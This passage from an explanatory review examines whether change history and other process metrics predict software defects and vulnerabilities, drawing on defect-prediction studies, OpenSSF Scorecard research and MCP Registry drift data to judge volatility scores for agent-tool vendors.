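Majumder, Mody and Menzies (2020), in *Revisiting Process versus Product Metrics*, checked these findings on 722,471 changes from 700 Java projects on GitHub. The best models using process metrics had a median recall of 98% and a median AUC of 95%. For product metrics the figures were 44% and 54%, so the ranking was close to random. Combining the two kinds was no better than using process metrics alone. The product models stagnated here too. They wrongly flagged about 80% of the files that had been defective in the training data but no longer were, while the process models wrongly flagged roughly none.

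These gaps are much wider than in the earlier studies, probably in part because of how the data were built. For each buggy version of a file, the data also contain the repaired version, labelled clean. If a repair touches a few lines, both versions have almost the same length and complexity, so code metrics barely distinguish them. The number of developers or the time since the last change can differ more. The labels are also rough, since they depend on a search for words like "bug", "fix" and "crash" in the change notes to identify repairs. In the median project, 37.6% of cases were defective, probably far more than the share of vendors that will have a serious incident.

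The direction of the result still seems reliable, because a test on each project's last three releases gave similar results to randomly split data. Process metrics were also quicker to collect. Extracting the product metrics took seven days on five machines, while the process metrics and defect labels took two days on one.

Majumder and colleagues disagree with earlier work about which metrics matter. They ranked the process metrics by their importance to the model, once using all 700 projects and once using five projects picked at random, and the two rankings were very different. On all 700 projects, the most important metric was the average number of developers working on files that changed together with the file in question. The difference between the rankings is a good reason not to copy the weights for a vendor score from a well-known study of one or five systems.

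Unlike Rahman and Devanbu, they also found that the learning method mattered. Random forests, which combine the votes of many decision trees, beat the other three methods even though only those three had been tuned.

### Would a vendor's long-run average be static?

A volatility score might use a vendor's average rate of change over its whole history. Suppose a vendor publishes two versions a month for 20 months and then ten in a single month. Its lifetime average rises from 2.0 to 2.4 versions a month, while its average over the last three months rises to 4.7. The longer the history, the less a new burst can move the lifetime average, so the score would be nearly static even though it comes from process data.

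Five of the 14 process metrics in the 12 Apache projects behaved this way, with a median stasis above 0.93: two measures of developer experience, the main author's share of the code, the number of minor contributors, and the number of different developers to date. The other nine, including the number of developers active in the current release, were all below 0.32. Counting developers cumulatively instead of per release made the metric static. Models built on the five static metrics had a median AUC of barely 0.8, compared with over 0.9 for models built on five of the others.

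However, that comparison doesn't isolate the effect of stasis. The static metrics mostly measure who wrote the code, and the others mostly measure recent activity, so that difference could explain the gap.

Pooling seems to have a similar effect. Majumder and colleagues took the median of the files' process metrics for each package, a group of related files. Stasis went up and prediction got worse on most measures. A vendor average would pool far more files than a package median does.

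Stasis is a flaw if the trouble moves around. In an active program, defects do move, because the team keeps working on different parts. Vendors may be different. If some are careless year after year, a slow-moving average would reflect that, which would help a buyer signing a three-year contract. An AUC of 0.8 is also well above chance. For deciding whether to install today's release, a recent window is probably better. Finding out whether the same vendors keep having incidents would take records from several periods.

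### Evidence on the other side

Majumder and colleagues counted six earlier papers that compared process and product metrics. Four favoured process metrics, one found a tie and one favoured a combination.

Madeyski and Jureczko (2014), in *Which process metrics can significantly improve defect prediction models*, report the result that should most worry a designer of a volatility score. They started with models that used only product metrics, as a company with existing measurement tools might, then let the models also use one process metric at a time. The models predicted defects in the next release of open-source and industrial Java projects. They measured the share of classes that testers would have to check, in the predicted order, to find 80% of the defects, so a lower share is better.

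| Process metric offered | Product metrics only | With the process metric | Significant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of changes | 56.9% | 53.8% | No |
| Number of developers | 56.9% | 52.9% | Yes |
| Lines added and deleted | 52.1% | 50.2% | Yes |
| Defects in previous version | 55.8% | 55.9% | No |
| All four | 52.7% | 49.1% | Yes |

(The starting figures differ because some metrics were unavailable for some projects.)

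Even the significant gains are modest, and testers would still have to cover about half the classes. The number of changes and the number of past defects correlated most strongly with defects, but neither significantly improved the predictions. Madeyski and Jureczko therefore warn against choosing metrics by correlation alone. At least one process metric helped in every industrial release, but none helped in 8 of the 19 open-source releases.

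This contradicts the Apache study less than it might seem to, because Madeyski and Jureczko never tested process metrics without product metrics. It suggests that a count of changes adds little when a buyer can already measure the code.

Process metrics also don't work for new code, because it has no history. For this reason, *The Repeat Offenders* (2025) uses only product metrics to predict which functions will be extremely prone to bugs. Its review of past work notes that product metrics other than size have done badly in some studies of whole files but well in studies of single functions. *A Defect is Being Born* (2026) combines process metrics with 111 product metrics to forecast the number of defects in a project over time.

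### What carries over to vendors

All these studies rank parts of programs, mostly against other parts of the same program. The people who work on one program tend to share habits, so a file with 14 recorded changes has probably seen more work than a file with two, but vendors may record their work quite differently from one another. Madeyski and Jureczko point out that developers may hold back changes for fear of breaking the build, or work in branches that the measurement misses.

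Change counts also depend on a product's stage. In the industrial projects, the average class had fewer than one change per release because those products were in maintenance. In the open-source projects, the average ranged from 1.9 to 7.8. A buyer comparing raw change counts across such vendors would mostly learn which products are still under active development.

For an open-source tool with a long record, the evidence favours using several process metrics measured over a recent period, including the number of developers. Many agent tools don't have such a record. The 700 GitHub projects all had at least eight contributors and four releases, while 59% of the servers in the official MCP Registry have published only one version. The number of developers, which helped most in Madeyski and Jureczko's tests, is always 1 for a vendor with one developer, so it can't distinguish between such vendors.

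For a closed hosted tool, the buyer can see only changes to the registry entry and the tool definition. The closest measure in these studies is the number of changes alone, which ranked near the bottom of the 25 methods and did not significantly improve predictions when added to product metrics. Changes to a definition could still predict breakage well, since a renamed parameter can break an agent's calls directly, but these studies tested only predictions of defects in code. A buyer with enough leverage could ask a hosted vendor for the missing figures, such as the number of developers and recent bug fixes, but would have to trust the vendor's answers.

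## Does a defect model trained on some projects work on others?

A defect model trained on some projects usually doesn't work well on others, though some remedies help. A vendor score faces this problem because most vendors have too few recorded incidents to learn from. At a base rate of 5% a year, a vendor would take 20 years on average to have one serious vulnerability. Whoever builds the score has to train it on vendors that have had incidents and apply it to the rest. In ordinary software, researchers call this cross-project prediction.

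### One project predicting another

In *Cross-project defect prediction* (2009), Zimmermann and four colleagues report a large test on 12 systems, eight from Microsoft (including Internet Explorer and the Windows kernel) and four open-source (including Firefox). Some had several versions, which gave 28 data sets. For each part of a system, they measured churn, complexity and the bugs found before release, mostly relative to size. They trained a model on one data set and tested it on another, leaving out invalid pairs such as a later version predicting an earlier one.

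This gave 622 tests, of which 21 (3.4%) succeeded, meaning that precision, recall and accuracy were all above 0.75. *A systematic mapping study on cross-project defect prediction* (Herbold, 2017) gives the average precision of the 622 tests as 0.374. The threshold is demanding, however, since only two of the six models that Zimmermann lists for predicting defects within a single project had both precision and recall above 0.75.

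Defect prediction between Firefox and Internet Explorer worked in only one direction. The model trained on Firefox found 88% of the defective parts of Internet Explorer, with a precision of 76%, but the model trained on Internet Explorer found 4% of the defective parts of Firefox, with a precision of 54%. Both projects are browsers, so having the same purpose was not enough for prediction to work in both directions.

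Zimmermann left the reason open, but the traits that helped offer a clue:

| Training and target project | Precision | Recall | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both use code reviews | Up | Up | Down |
| Both serve end users | Up | Up | No clear effect |
| Neither uses a database | Up | Up | No clear effect |
| Target has more pre-release bugs for its size | Up | Up | Down |
| Same domain, such as browsers | No clear effect | No clear effect | Up |
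| Different companies | Down | No clear effect | No clear effect |
| One open source, one not | No clear effect | Up | Down |

A model learns from its training project what counts as a high level of churn or bugs. If the target project has lower levels throughout, the model will flag almost nothing, which would produce the very low recall seen on Firefox.

Combinations of traits helped more. Tests succeeded 32.4% of the time when the target had more pre-release bugs and more varied complexity than the training project, and the two ran on different operating systems or both ran on Windows. But the 28 data sets came from only 12 systems, so the pairs overlap heavily and the evidence for each trait is weaker than 622 independent tests would provide.

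### Training on similar cases

Pooling many projects causes the opposite error. Turhan, Menzies and colleagues, in *On the Relative Value of Cross-Company and Within-Company Data for Defect Prediction* (2009), used code metrics from seven NASA products and three products of a Turkish software company. They compared models trained on a product's own data with models trained on all the other products in its set. Herbold gives the median results:

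| Products | Training data | Recall | Share of clean parts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| NASA | Own | 75% | 29% |
| NASA | All others | 97% | 64% |
| Turkish company | Own | 88% | 29% |
| Turkish company | All others | 95% | 65% |

If five of 100 vendors will have a serious vulnerability and the NASA rates hold, a model trained on other vendors' data would catch nearly all five and wrongly flag about 61 of the other 95. A model trained on the vendors' own data would catch about four and wrongly flag about 28.

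Turhan and colleagues' remedy was to discard dissimilar training data:

1. Take the logarithm of every measurement, so that a few huge files don't dominate.
2. For each part of the target, find the 10 training parts whose measurements are closest to it.
3. Train the model only on the parts selected this way.

This lowered false alarms in both sets of products, but it also lowered recall. Turhan and colleagues' method therefore misses more defects in exchange for fewer wasted reviews, which may suit a buyer whose audits are expensive.

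### Rescaling, shared features and bellwethers

Another remedy keeps all the training data and changes the scale. Watanabe and colleagues proposed this formula in 2008:

rescaled value = value × (training project's mean / target project's mean)

Suppose files in the training project average 6 changes each and files in the target average 24. Rescaling by the ratio of these averages turns a target file's 36 changes into 9, which is also high for the training project. Herbold reports that, in a test on two projects, this rescaling raised recall from 0.50 to 0.65 while precision fell slightly, from 0.75 to 0.73. Camargo Cruz and Ochimizu proposed a version that takes logarithms and then shifts the values using the projects' medians.

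Rescaling is awkward for a vendor score. A project has hundreds of files, so each file can be compared with the project's average, but a vendor score has only one churn figure per vendor, and every vendor would look average if compared with itself. A designer would have to rescale within groups of vendors, such as hosted services and downloadable packages, which might hide real differences in risk between the groups.

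Transfer component analysis goes further and replaces the measurements. Nam and colleagues' version for defects first picks one of five ways to standardise the data, including leaving it unchanged. It then computes new features from the old ones, chosen so that the training and target projects look alike, and trains an ordinary model on them. Computing these features requires a table with a row and a column for every training case, which is very slow for large data sets, but vendor data would probably be small enough.

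*Bellwethers* (Krishna and Menzies, 2017) proposes a much simpler method, which trains a model on each project in turn, tests it on all the others, and keeps the project whose model predicts best. That project is called the bellwether, and only its data are used to make predictions for new projects. These predictions were about as good as those of transfer component analysis and two other transfer methods. *Learning Actionable Analytics from Multiple Software Projects* (2017) uses the same round-robin procedure to find a bellwether, then uses the bellwether's data to derive plans for improving a project.

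A bellwether vendor would need enough incidents to train a model, and the other vendors would need enough incidents to show which candidate's model predicts best. Few vendors are likely to have enough to train a model, but a large publisher with many tools might.

Vendors with some history of their own can combine it with other vendors' data. *Empirical evaluation of the effects of mixed project data* tested this on 73 versions of 41 projects. Adding outside data to a project's full history improved predictions significantly, but the effect was small.

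### A benchmark and its correction

Until 2017 it was hard to tell which remedy was best, because researchers had tested them on different data with different measures. In *A Comparative Study to Benchmark Cross-project Defect Prediction Approaches*, Herbold, Trautsch and Grabowski (2017) re-created 24 methods and ran them on five collections of data. They scored each method by how many others ranked significantly above it, averaged over four accuracy measures. The best possible score was 1.

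Camargo Cruz and Ochimizu's rescaling ranked first, with the maximum score of 1. Models trained on the target product's own data scored 0.805, which suggested that data from other products could be better than a product's own. Pooling the untreated data from all the other products beat 16 of the 24 methods.

Within days Yuming Zhou, a professor at Nanjing University, noticed that some methods with better average results had worse ranks. The three published *Correction of "A Comparative Study to Benchmark Cross-project Defect Prediction Approaches"* (2017), which explains that a statistics package had returned test values where they expected average ranks. On the largest collection the ranks should have run from 1 to 135, but the values ran from 0 to about 27. Because a gap had to exceed 1.26 to count as significant, many methods that really differed came out as tied.

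After the correction, the same rescaling method still came first, at 0.917, but own-data models were a close second. Methods by Turhan, Menzies and Watanabe, which the original had placed just behind the winner, fell out of the group within 10% of its score. Untreated pooling now beat 17 methods, and only six beat it. The corrected AUC figures for three collections show how uneven the benefit of a remedy can be:

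| Collection | Untreated pooling | Best remedy | Product's own data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five Java systems | 0.72 | 0.77 | 0.79 |
| Four open-source projects with strict processes | 0.63 | 0.68 | 0.86 |
| Three products with hand-checked defect labels | 0.79 | 0.74 | 0.83 |

The scores in the last column are somewhat inflated because those models were trained and tested on parts of the same release. The gap in the middle row is still large, and in the bottom row the best remedy did worse than no remedy. Transfer component analysis finished running only on the collection in the bottom row, where its AUC was 0.69.

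Herbold and colleagues also applied Zimmermann's threshold of 0.75, a part of the benchmark that the mistake did not affect. For 10 of the 86 products, at least one of the 24 methods met the threshold, and nine of those products had fewer than 100 parts. The most successful methods met it on four products each, as did a rule that calls every part defective. Models trained on a product's own data met it on only 13 products, so transfer does not fully explain the low success rate.

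Flagging all code as defective is even harder to beat when methods are judged by cost. *Benchmarking cross-project defect prediction approaches with costs metrics* (Herbold, 2018) compared 26 methods on three cost measures, and on average none did better than this baseline. The methods' ranking by cost was also unrelated to their ranking by accuracy.

That result may not carry over to vendors, because defects were common in Herbold's data. One of his measures counts a missed defect as 15 times as bad as a needless review, which makes it worth reviewing any part with more than a 1 in 16 chance of a defect. In his two collections, 34% and 17% of the parts were defective, well above that threshold. If five vendors in 100 are bad, reviewing all of them means 95 needless reviews, and reviewing none means a loss equal to 75 needless reviews. A score with the pooled NASA error rates would bring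 the loss down to about 63, so a crude transferred score could be worth using when incidents are rare, if its error rates hold for vendors.

The underlying data have faults too. *An empirical study of public data quality problems in cross project defect prediction* (Sun, Li and Sun, 2018) examined 65 releases from the most widely used collection. It found duplicate cases in 52 of them, and cases with identical measurements but opposite labels in 28. Removing these cases changed the results considerably for most releases. The worst-affected releases appear to come from proprietary projects, which the benchmark left out.

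### Results that change with the period

A buyer would train a score on past incidents and use it on future ones, but many cross-project tests ignore dates. Bangash, Sahar and colleagues (2019) tested five of the benchmark's methods in date order in *On the Time-Based Conclusion Stability of Cross-Project Defect Prediction Models*. They sorted releases of 14 open-source Java projects, from 1999 to 2009, into six-month periods. They trained the models on earlier periods and tested them on later ones, leaving out a period in between so that bugs had time to surface.

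The results depended heavily on the period. One method's F-score, which combines precision and recall, fell from above 0.8 to about 0.35 when the dividing date moved by six months. AUC was much steadier but low, averaging between 0.55 and 0.64.

Changing base rates could explain much of this. In the Xerces project, 15% of classes were defective in release 1.3 and 74% were in release 1.4, less than four months later. A rule that flags every class would have an F-score of 0.26 on the earlier release and 0.85 on the later one, though it can't distinguish defective classes from the others. AUC does not depend on the base rate in this way.

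The ranking of the methods also changed. The rescaling method that ranked first in the benchmark came last of the five in all four of Bangash and colleagues' set-ups. The comparison is not entirely fair, because they used only decision trees, and in the corrected benchmark that method did best with a different learning technique.

The method that came first in all four set-ups used no defect records. It counts how many of a part's measurements are above the project's median and treats parts with high counts as defective. A similar method could score vendors without records of past incidents. But it would assume that high values mean risk, which a volatility score has to establish, and a buyer would still need incident records to check that assumption.

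Recent work has not found a reliable way to predict when transfer will succeed. *Cross-Project Bug Localization* (2026), on finding the code responsible for a reported bug, cites a review of 90 defect-prediction studies. The review found that transfer helped in some conditions and hurt in others, and that no single factor reliably predicted which. Researchers continue to propose remedies, such as *Multi-stage Dynamic Selection for Cross-Project Defect Prediction* (2026).

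*Understanding Software Defect Prediction* (2026) found that some of the relationships between measures of a model's uncertainty and its accuracy and calibration within a project reversed after transfer. A buyer therefore can't assume that a confidence measure that worked on the training vendors will also identify doubtful scores for new ones.

### Two vendors with equal churn

Suppose two more invented vendors, Ashdown and Quillon, each change 6,000 lines in a year and introduce one defect for every 500 lines:

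| | Ashdown | Quillon |
|---|---|---|
| Lines changed | 6,000 | 6,000 |
| Releases | 60 | 2 |
| Code | Public | Private, hosted |
| Defects introduced | 12 | 12 |
| Defects publicly reported | 9 | 3 |

Ashdown and Quillon would score differently on many measures because of their release habits alone. Ashdown has made 30 times as many releases as Quillon. The formula of Graves and colleagues adds up the logarithm of each change's size. If each release counts as one change and we ignore the age of changes, the formula gives Ashdown 276 points and Quillon 16. A model trained on vendors like Ashdown would rate Quillon as nearly inactive.

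A model that needs lines changed or number of developers also won't work on Quillon, whose code is private. *Understanding Software Defect Prediction* had the same problem and left out one collection because some of its data sets had no measurements in common. Limiting the model to measurements available from both vendors would let it run on both, but would discard most of the evidence about Ashdown. That evidence includes process metrics, which Rahman and Devanbu found transfer better than code metrics.

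Differences in how vendors report defects are the hardest to correct for. Outsiders can inspect Ashdown's code and file reports, while Quillon's staff may fix a fault without telling anyone. A model trained on vendors like Ashdown predicts 1.5 reported defects per 1,000 changed lines, and one trained on vendors like Quillon predicts 0.5, although the true defect rate is 2 for both. The first model predicts nine reports for Quillon, and when only three appear it seems to have overestimated the risk threefold, even though it underestimated the number of defects. Adjusting the score to Quillon's lower rate of reported defects would make it match the public record more closely but reflect the real risk less accurately.

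Training separate models for public and hosted tools would avoid mixing their different reporting rates, but each model would have fewer incidents to train on. Separate models also wouldn't reveal how many defects the hosted vendors never reported. To estimate that number, a buyer would need evidence that doesn't depend on voluntary reports, such as its own logs of failed calls or an audit of a random sample of vendors.

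## Does change history predict security vulnerabilities?

Change history helps predict vulnerabilities, usually more than code complexity does, but much less reliably than it predicts ordinary defects. Most models either miss the majority of vulnerable components or flag so many safe ones that few teams could check them all. The results are even worse when researchers limit a model to the vulnerability reports available at the time of the prediction.

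### Why vulnerabilities are harder to predict

People run into ordinary defects by using software, but a vulnerability often does no visible harm until somebody looks for it. The number of recorded vulnerabilities therefore depends on how many people have looked and how hard.

Vulnerability reports also come late, and some never come. *Data Preparation for Software Vulnerability Prediction* (2021), a review of the research, notes that some organisations fix vulnerabilities without publishing an advisory. Researchers rarely learn of unfixed vulnerabilities, because publishing them would help attackers. A typical data set therefore contains some components known to be vulnerable and many others that researchers treat as safe because nobody has reported a vulnerability in them.

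Vulnerabilities are also rare. By April 2009, the US National Vulnerability Database had listed 66 for Windows Vista, which has more than 40 million lines of code.

### Windows Vista

Zimmermann, Nagappan and Williams (2010), in *Searching for a Needle in a Haystack*, tried to predict which Windows Vista binaries would need a security fix after release. They measured each binary's churn, complexity, dependencies and test coverage, and the structure of the organisation that wrote it.

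The number of edits had the highest rank correlation with the number of vulnerabilities, at 0.29, compared with 0.28 for lines of code and 0.25 for total churn. Nagappan and Ball had earlier found correlations of 0.59 to 0.65 between churn and post-release failures in Windows Server 2003.

That comparison makes churn look worse than it is, because vulnerabilities are rare and their rarity limits how high a rank correlation can be. If 5% of the binaries had one vulnerability each, a measure that ranked every vulnerable binary above every safe one would have a correlation of only about 0.38.

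Zimmermann and colleagues then trained models on a random two-thirds of the binaries and tested them on the rest, repeating this 100 times. With churn measures alone, the median precision was 0.67, though it ranged from 0.17 to 1. Recall was poor, and even the model that used all the measures found only about a fifth of the vulnerable binaries. The rankings were more useful. Depending on the measures, 42% to 62% of the ten binaries ranked riskiest were vulnerable.

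Another model used only the list of other binaries that each binary depends on. It doubled recall to 0.40, with a precision of 0.60. Zimmermann and colleagues suggest that dependencies reveal what a binary does. Binaries that connect to the internet, for example, have dependencies in common and are more likely to have vulnerabilities.

*Predicting Vulnerable Software Components* (Neuhaus, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2007), an earlier study of Mozilla's code, supports the same conclusion. It found that components with similar imports or function calls were likely to be vulnerable, and that components with a single past vulnerability were generally not likely to have another.

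If this carries over to agent tools, what a tool does (such as fetching web pages or running commands) may be a better warning sign than how often the vendor changes it. One past vulnerability would also be weak evidence against a vendor.

### Firefox and the Linux kernel

Shin, Meneely and colleagues (2011), in *Evaluating Complexity, Code Churn, and Developer Activity Metrics*, tested 28 measures as predictors of vulnerable files in the Firefox browser and in the Linux kernel in Red Hat Enterprise Linux 4. Fewer than 1.4% of the files in either project were vulnerable. For Firefox, they grouped 34 releases into 11 periods and used every three consecutive periods to predict the next. They had only one release of the kernel, so they trained and tested on random parts of it.

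In Firefox, models using churn, developer activity or all the measures combined found 68% to 88% of the vulnerable files and wrongly flagged 17% to 26% of the others. Models using only complexity had similar recall but more false alarms. They also flagged large files, so reviewers would have read at most 7% less code than if they had chosen files at random. In the kernel, no complexity model met the researchers' target of at least 70% recall with less than 25% false alarms.

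Precision was below 5% for every model in both projects. The base rate explains most of this. Suppose a model catches 80% of bad files and wrongly flags 25% of good ones:

| Share of files that are bad | Precision |
|---|---|
| 34%, as in one of Herbold's defect collections | 62% |
| 1.4%, the upper limit in Firefox and the kernel | 4% |

Shin and colleagues worked out the inspection workload for one Firefox release of about 11,000 files. The combined model flagged 2,640 files, which would take a single engineer more than seven years to inspect at one day per file, without days off.

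The Vista models had the opposite weakness, high precision and low recall. Differences in the training data explain part of this. Shin and colleagues randomly discarded safe files until they had equal numbers of safe and vulnerable ones, which makes a model flag far more files at a 50% cutoff. Zimmermann and colleagues kept the real proportions, so few binaries reached the cutoff.

Balancing the data this way also distorts the predicted probabilities. If 1.4% of files are really vulnerable, a file that a balanced model scores at 50% has only about a 1.4% chance of being vulnerable, even if the model is otherwise correct. A buyer who took the score literally would greatly overestimate the risk.

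The count of changes, the simplest volatility score, met the target by itself in all 80 Firefox tests but did not work well in the kernel. The number of developers was the only single measure that met the target in more than half of the 100 kernel tests. Shin and colleagues call relying on a single measure a dangerous practice.

### Why Microsoft's product teams didn't use the models

Microsoft's product teams adopted defect prediction but not vulnerability prediction. To find out why, Morrison, Herzig and colleagues (2015), in *Challenges with Applying Vulnerability Prediction Models*, rebuilt a vulnerability model for two releases of Windows. The model had a precision of about 0.75 and a recall of about 0.2, close to the Vista results.

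Binaries often exceed a million lines of code, too many for anyone to inspect, so the engineers wanted predictions for individual source files. At that level, precision fell below 0.5 and recall stayed below 0.2. Morrison and colleagues concluded that the models needed refining, possibly with measures specific to security.

A vendor score is coarser still, since it may cover a dozen tools. This matters less to a buyer than it did to Microsoft's engineers, who had to find the flaw to fix it. A buyer can choose another vendor, or give the tool fewer permissions, without knowing where the flaw is. But low recall hurts the buyer just as much, because a low score is little reassurance if the score flags only one in five bad vendors.

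### Training on what was known at the time

Suppose Larkfield, the invented vendor, ships a flaw in March 2025 and a researcher reports it in February 2026. A model trained in September 2025 would treat Larkfield as a safe vendor. A 2027 study might use the report to label Larkfield as vulnerable from March 2025 onwards. The study's model would then learn from information that no buyer had in September 2025.

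*The Importance of Accounting for Real-World Labelling When Predicting Software Vulnerabilities* (Jimenez, Rwemalika and colleagues, 2019) tested prediction models on the Linux kernel, the encryption library OpenSSL and the network analyser Wireshark. It compared models trained with perfect labels, which include information from the future, with models trained only on the labels available at the time. It scored them by the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), which is 1 for perfect predictions, 0 for predictions no better than chance and −1 for predictions that are always wrong. With only the labels available at the time, the average MCC was 0.08 for Linux, 0.22 for OpenSSL and 0.10 for Wireshark, significantly lower than with perfect labels.

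Sellitto, Sheykina and colleagues (2023), in *An Empirical Study on the Performance of Vulnerability Prediction Models*, repeated the exercise on two web applications written in PHP, phpMyAdmin and Moodle. Their model used 12 code metrics and no change history, but late reports would affect any model that learns from them. They tested it in three ways:

- They mixed all releases and split the files at random. The MCC was 0.85 for phpMyAdmin and 0.79 for Moodle.
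- They trained on three releases and tested on the next, using every label known when researchers compiled the data. The results were still good unless they discarded safe files to balance the data.
- They did the same with only the vulnerabilities published before the tested release came out. The results were generally worse and varied much more, and some MCC values were negative.

The high scores in the random split probably come from files that barely change between releases. The data cover 95 releases of phpMyAdmin, and a flaw can persist through many of them. If the same flawed file is in both the training and test data, the model only has to match the two copies.

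However, the third test may be too harsh. Sellitto and colleagues also labelled the test files with only the vulnerabilities known on the release date, so if the model correctly flagged a flaw that nobody had found yet, it counted as a false alarm. A fairer test would train on the reports available at the time and check the predictions against everything found later.

Shin and colleagues trained on earlier Firefox releases and tested on later ones, but they don't describe removing later reports from the training labels, so their recall figures may also be too high.

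### What OpenSSF Scorecard measures

A buyer usually judges a whole package or vendor and not single files. The best-studied tool for this is Scorecard, which the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), part of the Linux Foundation, launched in 2020. It examines a project's public code repository and runs 18 automated checks, each scored from 0 to 10. The total is an average weighted by risk. *OpenSSF Scorecard* (2022), a study of the tool, gives the weights as 10 for critical checks, 7.5 for high-risk ones, 5 for medium and 2.5 for low. These are some of the checks:

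| Check | What it looks for | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Maintained | Recent activity in a project at least 90 days old | 7.5 |
| Code-Review | Signs that a second person approved recent changes | 7.5 |
| Branch-Protection | Settings that restrict changes to the main code | 7.5 |
| Vulnerabilities | Known vulnerabilities that remain unfixed | 7.5 |
| Pinned-Dependencies | Outside components fixed to exact versions in build files | 5 |
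| Security-Policy | A published file on security reporting | 5 |
| License | A published licence | 2.5 |

Most of these checks measure how a team works, and Maintained comes closest to measuring churn. According to *Forecasting the Maintained Score from the OpenSSF Scorecard* (2026), a project gets full marks on Maintained if it averages at least one commit a week over the past 90 days. A volatility score would count the same activity against the vendor.

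Suppose Larkfield gets 10 for Maintained, Security-Policy and License and 0 for Code-Review, and the other checks give no result. Its total is (75 + 50 + 25 + 0) / 22.5, or about 6.7. If Larkfield then stops all work, Maintained falls to 0 and the total to 3.3, although the code hasn't changed. The Maintained check also can't distinguish between most small projects, since an earlier study of PyPI, the main catalogue of Python packages, found that 75.9% of packages scored 0 on it.

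### Do higher scores go with fewer vulnerabilities?

In *Do Software Security Practices Yield Fewer Vulnerabilities?*, Zahan, Shohan and colleagues (2022) started with the scores of almost a million packages on PyPI and npm, its JavaScript counterpart, and kept the 2,422 for which two public databases listed a vulnerability. Each extra point in the total score was associated with about half a vulnerability more. The total score explained only 4% of the variation in vulnerability counts, and models using the separate checks explained at most 12%.

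Zahan and colleagues suggest that popularity could explain the result. On average, 427 other packages depended directly on each package in their sample, so many people had reason to test or attack it. Good practice can also produce reports, since a security policy tells outsiders where to send them. An invented example shows how the better package can look worse:

| | Well-kept package | Neglected package |
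|---|---|---|
| Flaws in the code | 4 | 10 |
| Share that somebody finds and reports | 75% | 10% |
| Reported flaws | 3 | 1 |
| Reported flaws still unfixed | 0 | 1 |

Every package in the sample had at least one reported vulnerability, so the study can't show whether good practice makes a package more likely to have none. The scores were also recent, while the vulnerabilities could be years old, and some projects may have improved their practices because of a vulnerability.

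A later study, *Prioritizing Security Practice Adoption* (Zahan and Williams, 2025), measured a different outcome and found the opposite. It counted open vulnerabilities (publicly known but unfixed) in about 146,000 npm packages and their dependencies. It controlled for age, size, popularity, developer activity and number of dependencies, and matched packages with similar traits but different scores to get closer to cause and effect. Packages with higher scores had fewer open vulnerabilities and updated their dependencies sooner.

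Both results can be true. In the invented example, the well-kept package has more reported flaws but fewer open ones. The number of open vulnerabilities partly reflects how quickly a vendor applies fixes, so a vendor that rarely changes anything will do badly on that measure.

Treating a high volatility score as a sign of risk could therefore be wrong for some outcomes. Frequent edits may raise the chance of new flaws while lowering the number of old ones left unfixed. Similarly, Zahan and Williams found that the Maintained, Code-Review, Pinned-Dependencies and Branch-Protection checks all had strong links to security, but the direction varied with the outcome.

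Anyone who uses the published total to predict open vulnerabilities should first remove the Vulnerabilities check, because that check already measures them. Zahan and colleagues dropped it for a similar reason from their 2022 models, which used the checks separately.

Two papers from 2026 add little support for the total score. *AgOSS* (2026) ran Scorecard on 66 open-source farming projects and scanned the packages they depend on. The score had a rank correlation of 0.23 with the number of known vulnerabilities in those packages, 0.10 with the number per package and −0.04 with the number that attackers are known to have exploited. None of these correlations was statistically significant, though a sample of 66 could easily miss a weak one. *DCI* (2026), which proposes a new trust index for dependencies, repeats the 2022 finding and the explanation that popular packages attract more scrutiny.

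*Process-based Indicators of Vulnerability Re-Introducing* (2025) studies process metrics as warning signs that a commit will bring back an old vulnerability. Its dataset has 76 such commits, a small number for any model.

Scorecard also can't rate a vendor that has no public repository, which excludes many hosted agent tools. Even in open source, 41% of the 2.1 million npm packages that Zahan and Williams started from had no usable link to a GitHub repository.

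The Scorecard studies compare scores with previously reported vulnerabilities, but a buyer needs to know whether today's score predicts next year's reports. The Scorecard team regularly publishes results for popular projects, so researchers could test this by taking scores from an old set of results and counting the vulnerabilities reported over the following year, including those in packages with no earlier reports.

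## What do the records of agent tools show so far?

Nobody appears to have run that kind of forward test on agent tools. The closest evidence comes from two 2026 studies of the official MCP Registry, neither of which looked at incidents. Kraishan found that servers with silent changes in their history were more likely to contain code that a security scanner flags. Bharti found that servers that had changed before were more likely to change again. Both links are clear in the data, but a buyer who used either one to choose servers for review would miss many of the servers they were looking for, and most of the servers they reviewed would be false alarms.

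### Silent changes and scanner findings

Kraishan compared each version with the next for the 8,900 servers that had published more than one version. The comparison covered the one-line description, the packages to install and the address of any hosted service in each registry entry. Kraishan sorted the changes into three types, and one server can appear in several rows.

| Type of change | What the vendor does | Share of the 8,900 servers |
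|---|---|---|
| Additive | Offers a new package or address beside the old one | 21.0% |
| Breaking | Withdraws a package or address | 15.7% |
| Silent | Rewrites the description, or moves the service to another host, under the same server name | 40.6% |
| Any of these | | 51.1% |

About nine in ten of the silent changers had rewritten their description, which the registry limits to 100 characters. When Larkfield, the invented vendor, rewords its one-line description, the change counts as silent drift.

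A move to another host is more worrying, because the server keeps its name and the protocol doesn't notify clients that had already installed it. Kraishan found 370 servers (4.2%) that had moved. Kraishan thinks most of these were surely routine migrations, but a takeover would leave the same record. Such moves are rare over a single month. In *Remote MCP Endpoints After the Stateless Revision*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) followed a random sample of 1,000 hosted entries from 24 October to 24 November. Six listed a different address by the end, and three of them belonged to one publisher.

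Kraishan also scanned the source code of 14,353 servers for 31 text patterns that often go with security weaknesses. The scanner reported a high-severity finding for 11.1% of the servers. Among the 6,699 scanned servers with more than one version, those with silent drift had 2.96 times the odds of a high-severity finding (95% confidence interval 2.56 to 3.42).

### What an odds ratio of 2.96 means for a buyer

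Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, so an odds ratio of 2.96 does not make drifters 2.96 times as likely to have a finding. To get the actual shares, assume that 40.6% of servers drift silently and that 11.1% have a finding. These inputs are only for illustration, because the first comes from all multi-version servers and the second from all scanned servers. Out of 1,000 servers, the odds ratio then implies:

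| | Servers | With a high-severity finding | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drifted silently | 406 | 71 | 17.5% |
| Did not | 594 | 40 | 6.7% |
| All | 1,000 | 111 | 11.1% |

The odds of having a finding are 0.212 for drifters and 0.072 for other servers, a ratio of just under 3. A buyer who flags all 406 drifters would catch 71 of the 111 servers with findings (64%), while flagging 406 servers at random would catch about 45. However, 335 of the flagged drifters have no findings.

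This rule has an AUC of about 0.63, well below the 0.89 that D'Ambros and colleagues got by combining many process metrics on ordinary programs.

### What the scanner found

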